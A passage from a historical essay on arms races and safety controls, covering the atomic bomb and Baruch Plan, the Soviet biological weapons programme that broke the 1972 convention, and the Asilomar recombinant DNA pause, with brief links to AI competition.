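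It also matters who an accident would harm. A company that would lose its customers, or a laboratory whose own staff would fall ill, has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. If the harm would spread to everyone, each competitor needs some assurance that the others will be careful too. In the models, whether it helps for rivals to observe each other depends on whether they have an agreement. Being able to see a rival's work makes cheating on an agreement less attractive, but without an agreement it may only show two competitors that they are almost level.

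## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1950

Fear of losing a race led the United States to build the atomic bomb. The wartime Manhattan Project had a single commander and strict secrecy, and its scientists were careful enough to check whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. No comparable controls existed between rival countries, and a serious attempt to create them in 1946 failed. American leaders thought they might be behind Germany when they were far ahead, and later overestimated their lead over the Soviet Union.

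### Fear of a German bomb

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that German officials had held a secret meeting about it by the following April. Refugees from the Nazis were among the first to see the danger. In August 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb, and that the best reply would be the threat of another one.

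The United States took three years to respond to the warnings with a crash programme, and spent only about $15 million in that time. The head of the committee in charge filed away a British report on how to build a bomb and did not show it to his scientists. In September 1942, General Leslie Groves took over and the project received top priority for supplies. Over the next three years it spent about $1.8 billion, and at its peak it employed about 125,000 people.

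Wellerstein (2015), *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, shows from the project's files that fear of a German bomb peaked that summer. In June the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists were as able and well informed as his own. The argument also helped him get more support for his laboratory.

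At almost the same time, the Germans decided not to give a bomb priority. They thought it would take an immense effort, more than they could spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. They kept a modest research programme on reactors, and its scientists wrongly believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima, as Bernstein and Cassidy describe in *Physics Today*. The Allies, who wrongly thought they were behind, sped up their own work.

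Groves divided the project into compartments, so that most people knew only what their own job required. Scientists could talk more openly at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory that Robert Oppenheimer ran in New Mexico. But Roosevelt reserved policy questions for a small committee, and his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the scientists not to suggest policy.

Secrecy gave Groves a great deal of power over his staff but much less protection from spies. Ord cites one estimate that Soviet agents obtained about 10,000 pages of material, which probably saved the Soviet programme one or two years. Soviet scientists had guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb, because well-known physicists had stopped publishing.

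### How the project handled its own dangers

Dividing the work into compartments to keep it secret could make it more dangerous. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plants separated the rare kind of uranium needed for a bomb. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that the staff there did not know that storing too much of it together, especially in water, could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to send people to explain the danger, and the Army had to tell the engineers there part of the secret.

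A far larger danger had come up in the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos existed, when Oppenheimer was leading a small group of physicists studying bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, realized that an explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air or hydrogen in the oceans, which would release more heat and spread the reaction around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion. Oppenheimer took it to Compton, who later remembered thinking that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

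The group did more calculations at once and concluded that the reaction could not spread. Teller had found a danger only because he had made very cautious assumptions. Three of the project's physicists, Teller among them, set out the argument in a 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. It compares two quantities in a mass of very hot air:

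safety factor = energy lost as radiation / energy gained from nuclear reactions

If the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than the reactions can heat it, and the fire goes out. The physicists assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react about as readily as they could. Even then the factor stayed above 1, though it fell to about 1.6 above 100 billion degrees. That is a thin margin, but no bomb of the time could have come near those conditions. Heating enough air to that temperature would have required the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, and the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium.

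The report still ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The historian Alex Wellerstein remarks on his blog, Restricted Data, that this is less reassuring than one might like from people who were developing much more powerful weapons. The first test took place in July 1945, a year before the report appeared, so the people who approved the test had to rely on earlier calculations.

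Ord mainly objects that nobody outside the project reviewed those calculations, and that the physicists had a strong motive to reach the answer they did. He points to a later mistake by Los Alamos scientists who had more time and knew more. In 1954 they predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much, because a form of lithium they had treated as inert took part in the reaction.

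The physicists checked despite the competition, but checking took them very little time. We don't know whether Compton would really have given up the bomb, because the result favoured continuing the project.

The laboratory was less careful about a smaller but much more likely danger. Its physicists tested by hand how close a plutonium core was to a chain reaction, surrounding it with materials that reflected neutrons back into it. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, working alone at night, dropped a heavy brick of tungsten carbide onto a core. The radiation killed him within four weeks. The laboratory then required at least two people at such experiments. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same core, with seven other people in the room and only a screwdriver keeping the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. After that the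 laboratory had its staff run these experiments by remote control.

Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so wartime urgency does not directly explain them, although it may have shaped the habits of the people involved. They are also some evidence against the idea that people take more care when an accident would hurt them personally, since Slotin knew exactly what had happened to Daghlian.

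### The project after its rival dropped out

Control within the project mostly meant that Groves could get things done. It included no plan for stopping if the reason for building a bomb disappeared, and from late 1943 evidence grew that it had.

British intelligence concluded by the end of that year that the German programme was making no real progress. Its agents could follow Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, too easily, and they saw no sign of the enormous factories a bomb would need. Groves replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this until someone had explained away the reports that Germany had enough uranium. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was speaking of the race in the past tense.

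Alsos was an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944 its scientific head concluded from German documents, laboratories and interviews that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. According to Wellerstein, Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the spring of 1945.

Some of this caution was reasonable, because failing to find a secret project does not prove that none exists. Ord thinks that racing Germany made sense given what people knew. German scientists had worked out by July 1940 that plutonium could fuel a bomb, and Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. But he is also puzzled by how little the Allies spied on the German programme. The Manhattan Project's main justification was a belief about Germany, yet Groves set up a group to gather intelligence on the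 German programme only in late 1943, more than a year after Compton's memo.

Better intelligence might have changed little, since the bomb had acquired other purposes. Arjun Makhijani found that officials had suggested the Japanese fleet at Truk, a Pacific base, as a target when they had discussed using the bomb on Germany only vaguely. In *Rotblat Account*, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat remembers Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this down some forty years later and admits he may not have the exact words.

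Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Wellerstein calls him the only scientist there who left. Security officers accused him of spying for the Soviets, conceded that their file was worthless, and still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. He later asked why others had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some wanted to save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

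None of these reasons involves a rival with a bomb. Competition with Germany started the project, but it can't explain why people finished it.

Other scientists tried to influence how the government would use the bomb, mainly by warning of an arms race. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), which a committee at the Chicago laboratory completed on 11 June 1945, predicted that the race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome its head start. The committee opposed a surprise attack on Japan whether or not a deal with the Soviet Union was possible. It argued that an attack without warning would destroy the trust that a deal required. If no deal was possible, it thought the United States should keep its rivals unsure for as long as it could, because using the bomb would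 show them that it worked. The committee preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from all the United Nations.

James Franck took the report to Washington the next day, but an aide to Stimson misled him and he failed to deliver it in person, according to the Nuclear Museum. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, decided that a demonstration would not make Japan surrender, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

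On 17 July, Szilard tried again with 69 co-signers. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the full terms, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. Truman never saw it. Ord says James Byrnes, the new Secretary of State, blocked the petition. In the Nuclear Museum's more detailed account, it passed up the chain of command to Groves, who held it until August, and one of Stimson's assistants then filed it as secret. Truman might well have rejected it anyway, but the chain of command that had made the project so fast also let Groves decide which objections reached the president.

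### The Baruch Plan

A few people considered international control before the bomb existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating. Churchill refused. Ord believes that Bohr had persuaded Roosevelt, but Zaidi and Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), find that Bohr mainly gave Roosevelt the idea that he might be a security risk. In September 1944 Bush and his colleague James Conant warned Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years, and recommended sharing scientific information under international inspection.

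The first detailed plan came in March 1946, from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Oppenheimer and the committee's other consultants did most of the work. They thought inspectors alone could never police national nuclear industries, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations with safer fuel. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages.

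The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system broke down, each government would have some dangerous facilities and none would have a monopoly. The plan was meant to keep any country from gaining a large lead by breaking the agreement, so it did not depend on the agreement lasting forever.

It had technical and political weaknesses. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes so that nobody could easily turn it into a bomb, but this does not work. They also said nothing about punishing violations, because they did not want to seem to distrust the Soviet Union.

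Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position at the United Nations, largely because Congress liked him. Baruch did not want to be a messenger boy for someone else's report, and he made several changes before presenting the plan on 14 June 1946:

- Violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack.
- No country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape punishment.
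- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.
- Private companies would keep most mining and refining.

The US Energy Department's history, published by OSTI, describes enforcement as Baruch's one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe give more weight to the survey, and they are probably right, because it would have let the United States learn Soviet secrets and then walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, made the same point at the time. He said the Soviets could bargain only with information about their scientific progress and their uranium, and under the plan they would have to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue.

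Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

Baruch focused heavily on the veto, although Acheson and others thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council voted. Soviet leaders softened their position on inspection slightly that autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that in October one of their scientific advisers warned that they seemed to oppose verification altogether. Cables from Stalin's papers show that in November he approved a call for special inspection bodies within the Security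 Council system, where the Soviet Union would still have had a veto.

In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks.

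### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, since several causes could each have produced it. Competition plays a larger part in some of the explanations they collect from historians than in others.

One explanation is that Stalin would have rejected any plan that denied him a bomb. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, before the United States offered any plan for control, and he opposed letting in foreign inspectors. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin was already close to having one. This is an exaggeration, because Soviet scientists were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor in 1946, but Stalin did expect to catch up. This explanation strongly supports the view that competition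 prevented control. It also makes Baruch's changes look less important, since a better offer would probably have failed too.

Historians who look more closely at Washington find that American officials were mostly unwilling to give up their lead either. The officials thought the bomb offset the larger Soviet army in Europe and gave them power in negotiations. By the middle of 1946 they had lost any hope of agreement they had, and both sides were negotiating for propaganda. Each side would accept control only on terms that left it safe if the other cheated, so the Americans wanted to disarm last and the Soviets wanted them to disarm first.

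But many of the same officials felt too little competitive pressure. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, engineers and good uranium needed for a bomb, and compared it to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. Officials who expected the monopoly to last many years had no urgent reason to trade it away. In the race models, a large lead lets the front-runner take more precautions, but in 1946 the belief in a large lead made this precaution seem unnecessary.

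Verification would have been hard even for sincere negotiators. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets to a country that had atomic bombs and the aircraft to deliver them. Distrust made the problem worse, and it came from disputes over Poland, Germany and Iran as much as from the bomb. The general rivalry between the two countries contributed more to the problem than the race to build the bomb did.

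Of the explanations for the plan's failure, confused policymaking has the least to do with competition. Baruch's advisers knew little about atomic energy, and he had told the public so often that the veto issue was vital that he could hardly compromise on it. Scientists who supported international control spent much of 1946 fighting over a domestic atomic energy law. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, and Stalin's decision of August 1945 makes that hard to dispute. If there was ever a good time to seek international control, it was probably before Hiroshima, when Bohr wanted to approach the Soviets. Ord points out that the United States would have lost little by doing so, since Soviet spies already had its secrets.

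### The Soviet test and the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The Franck Report had suggested it would take about that long, but the test still surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The United States learned of it by collecting radioactive dust from the air.

The government now had to decide whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than a fission bomb. In October a committee of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer unanimously recommended against it. Most of them wanted the United States to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviets did. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to invite other countries to make the same promise. They thought the promise would not need the inspections that had made the Baruch Plan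 so hard to negotiate, because a country could not develop the weapon without testing it and others could detect a test from far away.

Nobody yet knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work, so both countries would have been giving up a weapon that neither had. But Truman's military advisers did not want to risk the Soviets getting it first. On 31 January 1950 he met three senior officials for a few minutes and asked whether the Soviets could build one. They said the Soviets could, and he replied that in that case the United States had no choice.

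Of the decisions in this history, this one shows most directly that competition defeated a proposal for restraint, because the president cited the Soviet Union as his reason at the time. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its power from fusion in 1953 and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955. The American government never put Fermi and Rabi's proposal to Stalin, so nobody knows whether he would have agreed.

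## The ban on biological weapons and the Soviet programme that broke it

Fermi and Rabi's proposed ban on hydrogen bombs relied on detecting tests from far away. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons, which use germs or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. Nobody can detect work on these weapons from far away, and the agreement did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet leadership had already approved a large expansion of its programme, and kept it secret for most of the next two decades.

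### A weapon the Americans did not want

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme for offensive biological weapons, and by the end of 1972 the United States had destroyed its stocks. Nixon was under pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a centenary review. Biological weapons also "lacked military usefulness", according to an explanation of the decision quoted in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The United States could already threaten any attacker with nuclear weapons. Most top officials in the Soviet defence ministry also believed that nuclear weapons had far surpassed biological ones.

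Britain had given up its programme too, and proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, according to Leitenberg's testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The two superpowers then settled the final wording between them, removing the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspection. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

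The convention bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. It lets them keep germs and toxins for peaceful or protective purposes, since vaccine makers need the same cultures as weapon makers. Whether a laboratory complies therefore depends largely on what its staff intend. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, and intent would have been hard for them to establish anyway. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) describes the arrangement as self-policing. A government that suspected another of breaking the treaty could consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto on the Council.

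### Why the Soviet Union expanded its programme

The Soviet programme began in 1928 and had stagnated by the late 1960s. For decades the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Soviet leaders to suppress genetics, so few Soviet microbiologists understood the new molecular biology. Igor Domaradskij, one of the programme's scientists, later said that the military command had considered shutting the programme down.

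Zilinskas gives two men most of the credit for reviving the Soviet weapons programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted the country to catch up with Western genetic engineering. General Yefim Smirnov ran the programme and wanted to keep it. In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that national defence required weapons based on the new biotechnology. Former colleagues remember him saying that the committee would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas can't confirm the quotation, but several of the programme's former scientists told him that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons and saw them as a route to power and research money.

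Competition was both men's best argument. The General Staff thought the United States was ahead in most military technology and tended to copy whatever the Americans developed. It also worried about China after a border conflict in 1969. Many of the former scientists thought China would have been the main target, and Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could not reach any of the continental United States except Alaska. The Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, about four months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

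### Did Soviet officials believe the Americans were cheating?

The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after its competitor, the United States, had ended its own. Many people inside the Soviet programme didn't know that the American one had ended. Every former weapons scientist whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

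American agencies had encouraged the suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they had a double agent report that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

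Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the programme suggests that the deception may have caused a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since the deception could have expanded the anthrax work without influencing that decision. Leitenberg also notes that Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but those papers start in 1986, fifteen years after the decision.

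Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme was over. They may not have told anyone else, and military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to win money for new weapons. Many officers and scientists therefore probably believed sincerely that the American programme was continuing, which suited some of the people who briefed them.

### Biopreparat

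A secret order of 1971 called for a new organisation, Biopreparat, to run the civilian side of the programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes it as a drug and vaccine company that served as a cover for weapons work, with about half its staff working on new weapons and half on cures. The cover was plausible because the Soviet Union already had a large industry growing microbes for medicines and food supplements, but Biopreparat reported to a directorate of the General Staff.

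The defence, agriculture and health ministries had weapons facilities of their own. The programme involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, according to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the 2012 history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war and together could have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

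By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. Its scientists tried to engineer strains that could resist vaccines and antibiotics, but the stockpiles still contained only unmodified germs.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, staff at Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours without it. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that the military did not tell even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated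 the hospital records.

In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the meat story in the United States, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues heard them and found the account plausible, but wanted more evidence. They gathered more when Russia let them visit the city in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived, using gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with families and a government list of 68 people whose relatives received compensation. Some witnesses put the death toll at about 105.

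The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. Of these, 60 had lived, worked or attended army classes in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Beyond the strip, sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, the farthest about 50 kilometres away.

Five of the patients had been near the laboratory only because they were reservists attending classes that began on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, and almost never for the rest of the month. Tainted meat could not explain that pattern. Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from the compound that Monday, perhaps as little as a few milligrams and at most nearly a gram. They could not tell what the laboratory had been doing, but President Boris Yeltsin, the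 region's party chief in 1979, had already said in May 1992 that the KGB admitted military work was the cause.

### How the secret came out

Western intelligence had missed the Soviet programme completely until news of the accident leaked, according to Scientific American. American analysts then re-examined their satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that they found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited.

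U.S. agencies still disagreed about activity at the site. In the State Department's declassified *Intelligence Assessment*, written after the accident, most agencies on an intelligence committee saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to weapons stocks, but saw too little evidence of current production.

Secrecy inside the Soviet Union was even tighter for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because biological weapons were illegal. Very few officials had clearance, and military officers habitually lied to the Politburo. A satellite could photograph a Biopreparat plant without showing what it was for.

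The first clear account came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main research institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to end the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, under American pressure.

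That September Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military laboratories. Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders two decades later. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia withdrew the admission and again claimed that all the work had been defensive. Zilinskas notes that defectors and memoirs describe only the supposedly civilian side of the programme, so they do not reveal what the military laboratories did.

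### The attempt to add verification

Revelations about the Soviet Union and Iraq led members of the convention to start negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, in 1995. The Clinton administration doubted that anyone could fully verify the ban, but thought more openness might deter cheating. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had a 218-page compromise under which countries would declare some of their biological facilities and accept visits and investigations. According to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, more than 50 of the roughly 55 governments taking part that July supported using it as the basis for a final decision. The United States rejected it on 25 July, and the talks collapsed.

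The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Inspectors can check a ban on chemical weapons because relatively few factories make the key ingredients and they are easy to recognise. But almost any sizeable biology facility could turn to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would visit a nearly random sample of them, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat.

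Mahley also argued that visits would expose secrets. An inspector who saw a drug company's total capacity could estimate its market and profits, and the layout of its equipment might show a competitor how to produce more cheaply. The company could restrict what inspectors saw, but that might make it look guilty. The United States also had the largest declared biological defence programme, so it had the most military information to lose. But if countries could leave some defence work undeclared, a cheat could hide weapons research in that work.

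Commercial and military rivalry thus gave honest countries more to lose from inspection. Mahley's more basic objection was that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give reliable answers. Russia's experience suggests that this was too pessimistic, at least where the host cooperates, which a government with something to hide would be much less likely to do. American and European aid programmes that helped Biopreparat sites convert to civilian work also gave outsiders access to them, and Leitenberg says this provided assurance that the work had become legitimate.

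Ward thinks the protocol would have failed even without the American rejection, because every government had to agree and some wanted to weaken the ban. Russia proposed that a site holding less than a set quantity of germs should count as innocent, and wanted to exclude evidence from defectors, who had been the best source on its own programme. It also opposed investigations of suspicious outbreaks. When the Americans brought up Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation again blamed tainted meat. Many developing countries wanted aid and fewer export controls in return for their support.

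### What an unverified ban can do

Defenders of the convention can reply that it may still have restrained other countries, even though one member violated it on a huge scale. It had 175 member states by 2016 (*A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*), and most countries have never been caught with a biological weapons programme. But a country that doesn't want the weapons gives up nothing by joining, and some members may have wanted them. *Anthrax revisited* counts at least eight nations known or believed to have had offensive programmes that included anthrax up to the 1990s, though some, like the American one, ended before the treaty. Ward adds that China and Iran were among the suspected violators that took part in the protocol talks.

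American behaviour after Sverdlovsk is better evidence of restraint. Most of the agencies that assessed the accident thought the Soviet Union was probably cheating, yet there is no sign that the United States restarted its programme, and Soviet intelligence never found one. The treaty and the 1969 judgement that the weapons were of little use may both have helped, but it is hard to say how much each contributed.

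The ban also made cheating less useful. The Soviet Union could not deter anyone with weapons it denied having, and once Pasechnik defected, the treaty gave Britain and the United States legal grounds to demand that the programme end.

But the first defector from the Soviet programme came seventeen years after the convention was signed, far longer than the short delays a deal can survive in Fudenberg and Koh's model. So the Soviet Union had little reason to expect a response.

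The lack of verification also hurt the United States, which had stopped its weapons work as promised but had no accepted way to prove this to a suspicious rival. Any agreement from the US-China talks on AI would face the same problem. Some Soviet officers had doubted that their country needed biological weapons at all, but without regular inspections of American laboratories, they had little basis for disputing the claim by Smirnov and the KGB that the Americans were still at work.

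## The recombinant DNA pause and the race to make insulin

In February 1975, a month before the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss a new kind of genetic engineering. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that individual scientists organised this meeting, whereas governments organised the convention. The scientists had already stopped some of their own experiments and now had to decide how to restart them. Within three years, the rules that came out of the meeting were shaping a commercial race to make human insulin in bacteria.

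### What biologists feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points with restriction enzymes taken from bacteria. One of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so a piece cut from one organism's DNA will attach to a piece cut from another's. A researcher could use it to put a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide, and then put the plasmid into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. A plasmid used this way is called a vector. The bacteria copy the gene and may also make the protein it codes for.

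The controversy began with an experiment that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned but never finished. Berg studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz wanted to copy its genes inside *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the bacteria might carry cancer genes into people's intestines. Berg postponed the experiment, although several million people had already received polio vaccine that might have contained SV40, with no sign of a change in cancer rates (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991).

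Berg's restraint did not bind anyone else. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used EcoRI to combine two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. Other laboratories asked for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg recalled that he was "really shocked".

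### The letter and the conference

The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee, which published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in July 1974 (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new forms of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. The committee also called for an international conference and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. It acknowledged that it was worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

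The pause was planned control in the strict sense, since nobody had fallen ill. It came from the competitors themselves, including Boyer and Cohen, who both signed the call for it. Many scientists protested, but the halt was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The pause also held back fairly little research, since it lasted seven months and left most of molecular biology alone. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, describes how methods for reading DNA and for building it from chemicals improved a great deal in the meantime.

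The competition for ownership continued during the pause. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Some of their collaborators objected, and a Stanford official noted that it was awkward to file a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the safety discussions, according to Yi (2025) in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

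Berg chose the scientists who came to Asilomar, about 90 from the United States and 60 from 12 other countries. The organisers kept military uses and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Even the technical questions caused bitter arguments, because each specialist suspected that strangers would restrict their field the most. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about liability and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might regulate their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to agree on something. The next morning they approved a provisional statement with only four or five votes against. Cohen and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted no. Watson wanted to end the halt without such detailed restrictions.

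The published version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, let most work go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk:

| Risk | Expected danger | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms, but unlikely to cause more disease or spread differently | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
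| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological harm | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria and vectors |
| High | Possibly severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and vectors |

The weakened bacteria were a second barrier, since they would die if they escaped. A few experiments remained off limits, including work with toxin genes and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make something harmful. Berg and colleagues wanted the precautions to be strictest at first and to change as people learned more. They admitted that many of the dangers might be smaller than they suspected.

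### Rules attached to grants

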